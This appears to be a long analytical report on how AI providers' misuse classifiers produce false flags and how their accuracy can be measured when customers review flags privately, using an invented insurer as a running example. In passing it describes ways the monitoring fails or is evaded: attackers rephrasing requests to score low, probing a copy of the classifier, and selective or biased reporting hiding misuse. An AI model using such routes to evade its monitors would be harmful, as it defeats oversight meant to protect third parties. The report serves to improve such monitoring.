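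ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, criticises Anthropic's usage policy for specifying no notice period, appeal process or refund. The commercial terms, which are also part of the contract, added little beyond a promise to make reasonable efforts to give notice. ConductAtlas also points out that people who use Claude through another company's app can lose access because the app's developer broke the rules.

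Under terms like Anthropic's, a customer can argue that a provider that sees only "offensive cyber" and "high", on a raw flag with a 3.5% chance of being right, can hardly claim a reasonable belief that the customer broke the rules. The provider might still reasonably believe that there was a risk. A court would have to decide whether that was enough, and few customers would go to court over three days. Some countries' laws also limit how far a company can exclude liability, even towards another business.

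Outsiders never signed these contracts, so the liability limits don't bind them, but they would have difficulty proving their case. If a thief used Northmere's account to break into a hospital, the hospital would need to show that somebody carelessly cleared a flag, and Northmere might have deleted the evidence after 30 days.

### Placing costs on whoever can prevent errors most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to prevent every accident that would cost more than preventing it, and nobody else has to work out which accidents those are.

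The provider has more control than Northmere over flags caused by misread text, because it chooses the threshold and trains the classifier, and Northmere can do neither. Even at 5 cents a flag, a second check would cost the provider about $26 a month and save Northmere nearly $20,000 in staff time. If the provider pays for none of that time, it has little reason to add the check, except that annoyed customers may leave.

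For authorised work, the customer can usually do more. The engineer could register the dates and target of her test in five minutes, so that the monitoring software could recognise it. But the provider must offer somewhere to register a test, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement describes one. It is hard to blame customers for not registering tests until providers give them a way to do so.

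The customer is also mostly responsible for stolen keys, because it decides who holds them and how often to replace them. But the provider may notice the theft sooner, since it has seen stolen keys at other companies.

So who bears the cost should depend on what caused the error, but the customer is the one who reports the cause. If the provider paid only for classifier errors, Northmere could report the engineer's test as a classifier error and collect the money. Random audits would limit this, but an audit costs far more than the $40 at stake in a typical flag, so audits could cover only a small sample of flags.

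The more serious objection is that outsiders could be harmed. Suppose the provider could raise its threshold again after the second check, removing all 10 remaining false flags along with 6 of the 16 true ones. In the units used earlier, where a review costs 5 and a missed case of misuse costs 200, Northmere would save 80 by avoiding 16 reviews. If its reviewers would have caught the six cases, missing them would cost 1,200. Both companies would willingly agree to the change because the provider would get fewer complaints and Northmere would have less work, but most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the agreement.

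Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain at little cost will reach an efficient result wherever the law first puts the cost. That doesn't help here because future victims of misuse can't take part in the bargain. Somebody has to represent them, such as a regulator that sets a minimum detection rate or a court that makes a careless provider or customer pay.

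Providers do give some weight to harm to outsiders. An attack carried out with Claude would damage Anthropic's reputation, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule shows that it was willing to lose some sales to detect attacks. But misuse damages a provider's reputation only if it becomes public and people trace it to the provider's model, which probably happens in a small share of cases.

### Credits, error budgets and shared review costs

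The simplest remedy is a fee credit for each false flag. At $40 each, Northmere's 500 false flags would cost the provider $20,000 a month, which would give it a strong reason to add a second check. But customers, who already have reasons to clear flags, would also earn $40 for each flag they cleared and nothing for confirming misuse.

Error budgets come from software engineering, where Google popularised them. A team agrees on how much failure is acceptable, and if a service exceeds that amount, the team stops adding features and fixes the service. A provider could set a budget of, say, 50 false flags per million requests. Northmere's raw flags would be ten times that, so the provider would have to retune the classifier or add a check. With 10 false flags a month, Northmere would be well within the budget.

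A small team that sends 10,000 requests a month would have a budget of half a flag, so a single error would exceed it. The provider could pool small customers and apply one budget to the group. Security companies would need a looser budget because their false positive rate is higher. Under a uniform budget, the provider might find it easiest to stop serving them.

Sharing the cost of reviews avoids some of these problems. Suppose the provider pays half of a fixed $40 for every flag, whatever the review concludes. It would pay about $10,400 a month for the raw flags and $520 after the second check. Northmere doesn't gain by calling a flag false or, since the amount is fixed, by exaggerating its hours. It still has a reason to register its security tests because it pays the other half.

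A combination would probably work best. The provider and customer would share the costs of flags above an agreed budget, and when an appeal overturns a suspension, the customer would receive a full credit plus some compensation for lost work. All of these schemes give the provider a reason to flag less, so the contract should also set a minimum detection rate and require tests with planted cases. Otherwise the provider could save money by dropping the six true flags in the earlier example.

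Neither company's announcement offers any such scheme, and a provider that did would probably recover the money through its prices. OpenAI already charges for one data control, adding 10% to the price of its newer models for eligible customers who want their data kept in a particular region. Spreading the cost of wrong flags over all customers, as insurance would, seems fairer than leaving it with whichever companies are wrongly flagged, but it would make companies with few flags subsidise those with many.

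### How customers reacted to the 30-day rule

The clearest case of customers refusing a model because of its safety monitoring followed Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, but gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason about unfamiliar puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model. Running them would have left Anthropic with copies of the foundation's private questions, which are useful only while they stay private.

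European data protection law allows a supplier to store data for 30 days if the contract and the reasons are adequate. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too sweeping in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and that law. Many of these firms were probably unwilling to take the risk, or had promised their own clients stricter terms.

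In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the 30-day rule and that this could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. About a week later, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and reaffirmed its commitment to zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

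On 1 September Anthropic changed course and announced EFS. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the change as part of a release designed to address customers' concerns. The same day, Anthropic also cut costs for some users and adjusted its safety interventions, so a later rise in sales to banks wouldn't show how much the retention rule had deterred banks from buying.

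Anthropic's concession moved the records and the review to the customer but kept the monitoring and the 30 days of storage. The companies quoted in its announcement mostly praise their control over logs and encryption keys, and none mentions a lower rate of false flags. This fits their earlier objection to outside reviewers rather than to monitoring itself. The evidence is selective, since Anthropic chose the quotations and many of the companies had helped with the design. However, ARC Prize's refusal supports the same interpretation, because even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have protected its questions.

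### Trust after a wrong flag

A company can distrust a provider's access to its data before the provider has made any mistakes. Distrust caused by wrong flags grows as the company experiences them, and moving the records to another server doesn't remove it.

Customer review may even make the damage to trust worse. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have cleared a false flag without Northmere hearing of it, but under EFS, Northmere's own staff would see every flag that became a case. A customer that receives hundreds of false alarms a month may reasonably conclude that the classifier is poor, even though it is no worse than before.

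There is some direct evidence that wrong flags annoy people, but almost none that they drive customers away. In 2026, Anthropic's developer account announced that it would make some of Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible after users objected to them. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it expected more false positives while it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to get around, and it acknowledged that this would frustrate users. This is weak evidence that the users who complained minded secrecy more than error, since Anthropic made the change without asking them whether they would accept more false positives in return.

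Suspensions attract more attention. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity and reinstated him within hours, after his case had become public. Other customers might conclude that complaining in public gets accounts restored, which is little help to a law firm that can't discuss its work.

Experiments in a different setting suggest that errors by software are especially damaging to trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model perform, and so seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The participants forecast things like students' performance for small rewards, whereas a security team deciding whether to renew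 a contract has more at stake and more time to look at the figures.

### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

The effect of false alarms on the people who check them is much better documented, mostly in medicine. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 99% of the patient-monitor alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses who had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. Northmere's reviewers would see about 17 raw flags a day and a true one only about every other day.

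Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied on-screen reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Ignoring a pointless reminder is sensible and saves time, so a falling acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove harm.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the harm more directly in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern in experts. Radiologists who read the same mammograms in two settings missed 12% of cancers when half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the cases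 were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

If security reviewers behave similarly, the second automated check saves time and might also cut the share of real misuse they miss from nearly 30% to about 10%, because it raises the share of Northmere's flags that are real to 62%. That is just under the limit of about 11%, above which the provider would do better to suspend than to ask. The volunteers' 7% would be under that limit, and the radiologists' 12% would be slightly over it. Reading logs for half an hour with a checklist is a different task from glancing at a picture, so the real figures could be better or worse.

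Repeated flags on authorised work make reviewers less attentive. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey and interviews of staff at security operations centres, which monitor companies' networks. Analysts attributed many false alarms to legitimate activity that the software had correctly detected, much like the engineer's test. If she tests the login page every month, her colleagues will learn to close "offensive cyber" flags on her account at a glance, but a thief with her key would cause the same flags. Registering each test would help, because the reviewers would then see only the requests outside it.

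Training can also keep reviewers alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. Northmere could start each week by giving its reviewers a dozen planted cases, half of them misuse, and showing them what they missed before they open the real flags.

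## Keeping the classifier calibrated when few flags are checked

A provider normally uses its reviewers' conclusions to correct its classifier as well as to close cases. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often its flags are correct, so that about 90 of every 100 flags with a score of 0.9 are real misuse. Raw scores are seldom that reliable when misuse is rare. If reviewers read 1,000 flags that scored about 0.9 and found misuse in 40, the provider would learn that a score of 0.9 means a 4% chance of misuse on its traffic and could reset its thresholds accordingly.

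If the provider has the text as well as the labels, it can also retrain the classifier on its mistakes. A few hundred insurance claims about hacked laptops, each labelled harmless, could train it to distinguish a victim's account from an attacker's plan. Anthropic says it regularly updates its detection methods, including its classifiers, based on how people use its models.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) rules out this kind of retraining. Pogorelec reports that nobody uses EFS conversations to train models or classifiers. Resetting thresholds may still be possible, because it requires only a score and a disposition, and the ban she describes covers the conversations. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention using dispositions this way. A provider that did would have to separate "authorised use" from "classifier error", because counting the flag on the engineer at Northmere, the invented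 insurer, as a mistake would also make the classifier more lenient towards thieves.

### When Northmere answers 303 of 518 flags

In the running example, Northmere gets 518 raw flags a month, of which 18 are real misuse. Suppose it investigates all 518 but sends the provider answers for only 303.

| | False flags | True flags | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
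| Not answered | 200 | 15 | 7.0% |
| All flags | 500 | 18 | 3.5% |

The provider sees only the first row, so it would estimate a precision of 1% when the true figure is 3.5%.

Northmere could produce this pattern without lying. A reviewer can clear a misread paragraph in ten minutes, while a real case may involve lawyers and weeks of interviews, so the early answers would mostly be about false flags. The company may also prefer not to tell a supplier about an employee's misconduct. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing could leave more real cases unreported, because it lets customers choose whether to share anything about a flag.

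The error is large enough to change the provider's decision. With the costs used earlier, asking for a perfect review is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 2.5%. The true precision is above 2.5% but the apparent precision is below it, so the provider would wrongly conclude that these flags aren't worth reviewing.

Suppose it then considers a higher threshold that would remove 250 of the false flags and 7 of the true ones. Avoiding 257 reviews at 5 each saves 1,285, but losing seven true flags at 200 each costs 1,400, and the share of misuse that the classifier detects falls from 90% to 55%. The change would still look like a clear gain to the provider, because its 1% estimate implies losing only two or three true flags, at a cost of about 500.

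The provider wouldn't discover the mistake from the next month's answers. If Northmere answered at the same rates, the provider would learn of roughly 150 false flags and about two true ones, for an apparent precision of 1.2%. It would then have the same reason to raise the threshold again.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists and economists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it with the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Anyone who tests a prediction program on the released defendants is therefore testing it on people whom judges chose, partly for reasons that no database records.

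At Northmere, the company's decision to answer affects which outcomes can be observed, just as the judge's decision to release does. The provider's own decisions can also hide outcomes. If it suspends an account after the first flag, it never sees whether later requests would have confirmed its suspicion.

An estimate of precision can be unbiased even when some answers are missing. According to the medical review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient plays a part. Northmere could therefore answer only the flags with the highest scores without biasing the estimate, provided that the provider calculated precision separately for each score. In the example, however, Northmere's staff have read the text, and the estimate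 is biased because what they found affects whether they answer.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which a researcher can recover an exact figure from selective labels. Among cases that look alike in the recorded data, whether a case gets a label must be unrelated to its outcome. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Flags on law firms might fail the second condition, because many firms could never release the text and some might not report a conclusion either.

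When these conditions fail, the provider can still calculate limits on precision. If all 215 unanswered flags were false, Northmere's precision would be 3/518, or 0.6%. If all were real, it would be 218/518, or 42%. That range is too wide to set a threshold with.

An extra assumption narrows the range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops limits of this kind that also use the recorded data about each case. In a simple version for Northmere, the provider might assume that an unanswered flag is at least as likely to be real as an answered one, but at most ten times as likely. Precision would then lie between 1% and 4.7%. The true ratio in the example is about seven, so the range contains the right answer, but the provider could not have known from the 303 answers that ten was a safe guess.

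### Misuse that never raises a flag

The classifier misses 2 of Northmere's 20 misuse requests. These requests raise no flag, so no reviewer looks at them and the provider gets no labels for them. An auditor who checked all 518 flags perfectly would learn the precision but not the detection rate.

Doctors call the resulting error "verification bias". Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But patients who had no biopsy probably had cancer at about the same rate as those with the same scan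 result who did. That would mean about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan's real detection rate was about 57%.

This correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that the unchecked patients resemble the checked patients with the same scan result. If the provider applied it to Northmere's 215 unanswered flags, the provider would be assuming that 1% of them were real, so its estimate would still be 1%.

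The correction also becomes very unstable when there are few missed cases to count. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the estimated detection rate is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cancers, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none.

Northmere's position is much worse. If auditors checked 10,000 of its unflagged requests at random, which would take about 170 hours at a minute each, they would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two missed cases. If they found none, the corrected detection rate would be 100%. If they found one, it would represent about 100 missed cases, and the estimate would fall to 15%. No possible audit result would give an estimate close to the true rate of 90%.

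Checking requests that scored just below the threshold would find more misuse per hour, though not from an attacker who has learned to score low. OpenAI may also check some unflagged requests. Under Private Retention, one form of its Private Safety Processing, the text stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers. According to the documentation for the Decisions API, one of its newer services, OpenAI may keep flagged content "and a sample of requests" under this policy for automated safety review. If the sample includes unflagged requests, a slower and more capable model could search it for misuse that the first classifier missed. No person normally reads the sample, so misuse that both models miss would stay hidden.

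### Wrong answers

A customer's answers can mislead the provider even when they cover every flag. Suppose Northmere answered every flag but its reviewers wrongly cleared 30% of real misuse, as in the earlier examples. The provider would hear of about 12.6 true flags on average, and the apparent precision would be 2.4%, just under the 2.5% limit.

If the provider knew the 30% figure, it could divide 2.4% by 0.7 and recover 3.5%. Retraining has no such simple correction, because reviewers' mistakes tend to have a pattern. If reviewers always excused people who wrote like security testers, a classifier trained on their answers would learn not to flag that style, even when a thief copied it.

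### When the work or the misuse changes

Even a well-calibrated classifier goes out of date, because customers change what they do and attackers change their methods. Researchers call this drift. Suppose Northmere starts selling insurance against cyberattacks, and its claims handlers begin pasting in descriptions of break-ins. If the false positive rate on Northmere's traffic doubled to 0.1%, the classifier would raise about 1,000 false flags a month, and its precision would halve to about 1.8%.

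The provider would notice this quickly without reading anything, because Northmere's flags would rise from about 17 a day to about 34. It would then know to ask whether the cause was new business or a wave of attacks, which it couldn't tell from the count.

Drift in misuse is much harder to see. If attackers found a new way of phrasing requests and the detection rate halved to 45%, Northmere's monthly flags would fall from 518 to 509. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 23.

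Recent experiments show the same difficulty. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small programs to read a safety classifier's internal activity and estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. A sustained shift in those estimates triggered an alarm, with no new labels needed. They tested the system on traffic for the classifier Llama Guard 3, mixing in ten kinds of harmful material that the small programs had not seen in training, and it raised an alarm in all 100 runs. An automatic repair then restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 episodes within a fixed budget of new labels, and in 87 when limited only by the supply of data.

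These are good results, but the alarm typically sounded when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic, and misuse is only 0.002% of Northmere's traffic. The repair also needs correct new labels, which the provider lacks, although it does have the necessary access to the classifier's internals. In the experiment, another language model supplied most of the labels by applying a written policy.

Sandoval and Topcu also used their estimates to overturn verdicts that were probably wrong. This caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe material that the classifiers had missed, depending on the classifier and the dataset. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. At Northmere, a seven-point rise would add 70,000 false flags a month. The real change would probably be much smaller, because the test data contained far more harmful and borderline material than an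 insurer's traffic does, but a provider would have to measure it before using the method.

A provider that sees only scores could run a simpler alarm that watches for a change in the distribution of the classifier's outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests such alarms, but according to the paper, its benchmark measures the detection of an artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Northmere's new insurance business could set off such an alarm, and so could a harmless change.

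A few human labels can help base an alarm on real errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a method that supplements a limited number of human labels with a model's predictions. In one test, a question-answering model received harder questions from step 200 onwards, and its errors passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and an older method did so at about step 530. The improvement is modest, since both methods let the problem continue for more than 200 steps.

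The classifier can also fail when the provider updates the AI model it reads. Anthropic's probe, for example, relies on the model's internal activity, and a new version may represent the same sentence differently. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such a change by adding noise to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8, so a provider that monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

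By the formula Sahoo and colleagues give for their main kind of noise, adding 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions produces noise about 60% as long as the representation, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They describe the noise as tiny, a turn of about one degree. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. The experiment therefore supports the claim that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses better than it supports the claim that ordinary updates cause a collapse. Their advice to test the classifier on fresh labelled examples at every model update is still sensible.

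### Random audits

The most direct way to correct for missing answers is to choose flags at random and have someone reliable check them, whether or not the customer would have volunteered an answer. On average, a random sample of Northmere's 518 flags has the same precision as the full set.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 flags and finds 3 real cases. The estimate is 3%, close to the true 3.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range includes the misleading 1% and spans the 2.5% limit, so the provider couldn't use this audit to decide whether to keep asking about such flags. If the audits continued for a year and found 42 real cases among 1,200 flags, the interval would shrink to about 2.5% to 4.7%. But by then the classifier and Northmere's work might have changed, so the average might no longer be accurate.

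The provider can learn more from the same effort by auditing the flags that Northmere didn't answer. Of those 215 flags, 15 are real, so a random 100 would contain about 7. Each audited flag represents 2.15 unanswered ones, so finding 7 real flags implies about 15 in total. Adding the 3 cases that Northmere reported gives 18 of 518, or 3.5%. The 95% interval is now roughly 2% to 6%, which rules out 1%. This weighting works whenever the auditor knows each flag's chance of selection. The estimate also relies on Northmere's 303 answers being right, so the auditor should check some of those too.

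An audit needs someone who is allowed to read the text, so under zero data retention (ZDR) the customer must consent to an outside auditor. If customers can refuse after they learn which flags the auditor has chosen, the selection problem returns. Suppose Northmere withheld 20 of the first 100 flags and the auditor found 3 real cases among the other 80. All 100 could include anywhere from 3 to 23 real cases. The contract should therefore settle access before anyone draws the sample and include an agreed alternative for privileged files.

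### Planted test cases

Planted cases expose no customer text, and because their correct answers are already known, they can measure the detection rate, which an audit of flags can't. If the classifier caught 90 of 100 planted cases of misuse, the 95% interval for its detection rate on such cases would be about 82% to 95%.

The provider could run these tests on an account of its own, but tests inside Northmere's traffic would be more realistic for software that compares requests over several weeks. A single alarming prompt would test very little of that software, so the testers would need to spread an attack over days. They would also need to aim it at a dummy website and tell the few people at the provider who could otherwise suspend the account. They should remove the planted attacks from the flag counts, because 100 of them would far outnumber Northmere's 20 real ones.

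Planted harmless requests can measure the false positive rate, though rare errors take many tests to detect. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the provider would need about 6,000 planted requests with no flags. The requests would also have to look like Northmere's work.

The main weakness of planted cases is that they contain only attacks someone has already thought of, so a classifier could catch all of them and still miss a new method. Outsiders with an incentive to find new attacks can help. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays researchers to find weaknesses in its classifiers. A bug bounty can reveal a weakness, but it can't show how often misusers exploit it.

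### Evaluations that the customer runs

Northmere could test the classifier on its own records and send the provider only the totals, so no prompts would leave Northmere. This is especially useful before an update. Suppose Northmere runs last month's 518 flagged items through a new version. It flags 100 of the 500 false positives again, and 17 of the 18 true positives. The provider would learn that the update removes 80% of the known false positives but misses one true positive.

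The second result is weak because it rests on only 18 true flags. Keeping 17 of them is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. Replaying old flags also can't reveal new mistakes on requests that the old version let through, so Northmere should add a random sample of those requests.

The customer needs readable records, staff who can label them correctly, and a way to run the classifier. A provider may be reluctant to hand over a copy, because a thief could test attacks against it until one scored low enough. Running it inside protected hardware, as with the automated reviewer discussed earlier, would reduce that risk. A customer that wants fewer interruptions also has a reason to report results that favour a lenient version, so if one company reports a large improvement, the provider should check whether it holds elsewhere.

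Customers can already run a different classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that applies any written policy the user supplies. OpenAI recommends it where developers don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk and can accept slower answers. OpenAI tested the model by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Northmere could build a similar set of labelled examples and use the model as a second opinion on its flags, but the provider would learn little from the model's mistakes about those of the classifier that raised the flags.

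### Pooled counts

A customer may hesitate to report its misuse count because the number is embarrassing. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing individual records, can reduce the risk of embarrassment. Each customer adds a random number to its count before sending it, and these random numbers largely cancel out when the provider adds up the counts from many customers.

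Suppose 200 customers like Northmere each have 18 true flags a month, and each adds noise that typically changes its count by about 3. A customer might then report 15 or 20 instead of 18, so the provider couldn't infer from the report whether any particular flag was real. The combined noise would typically change the true total of 3,600 by only about 40, or roughly 1%.

This much noise hides a single flag but not the difference between 18 cases at a company and 180. Hiding that difference would take far more noise and far more customers. The provider would also need a separate pool for each kind of business, since an average across all customers would be a poor estimate for a security company or a vaccine maker.

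Pooling doesn't correct biased answers. If each of 200 customers reported only 3 of its 18 cases, the provider would get a precise estimate of about 600 cases when the true total was 3,600. The provider should combine pooled counts with random audits, which can show how much misuse the reports leave out.

### Training on text from customers who agree

Both companies' policies let them train on data that customers volunteer. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. With permission, the provider gets the text as well as the label, so it can train the classifier on what made a request harmless.

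The customers who agree will probably have the least to hide or protect. A classifier trained on flags from software start-ups might improve for start-ups but stay just as poor on hospital records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out more generally that a model trained only on cases with known outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest and may get them wrong.

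If a customer can't share flagged text, a description of it may be enough to correct the classifier. Northmere could report that the classifier wrongly flags "insurance claims in which the policyholder describes being hacked". The provider could then generate thousands of such claims, label them harmless and add them to the training data, much as Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers from artificial examples. Northmere could rerun its previously flagged text to check whether the new examples had fixed the mistake, and tests with planted attacks disguised as insurance claims would show whether the classifier had started to miss real attacks.
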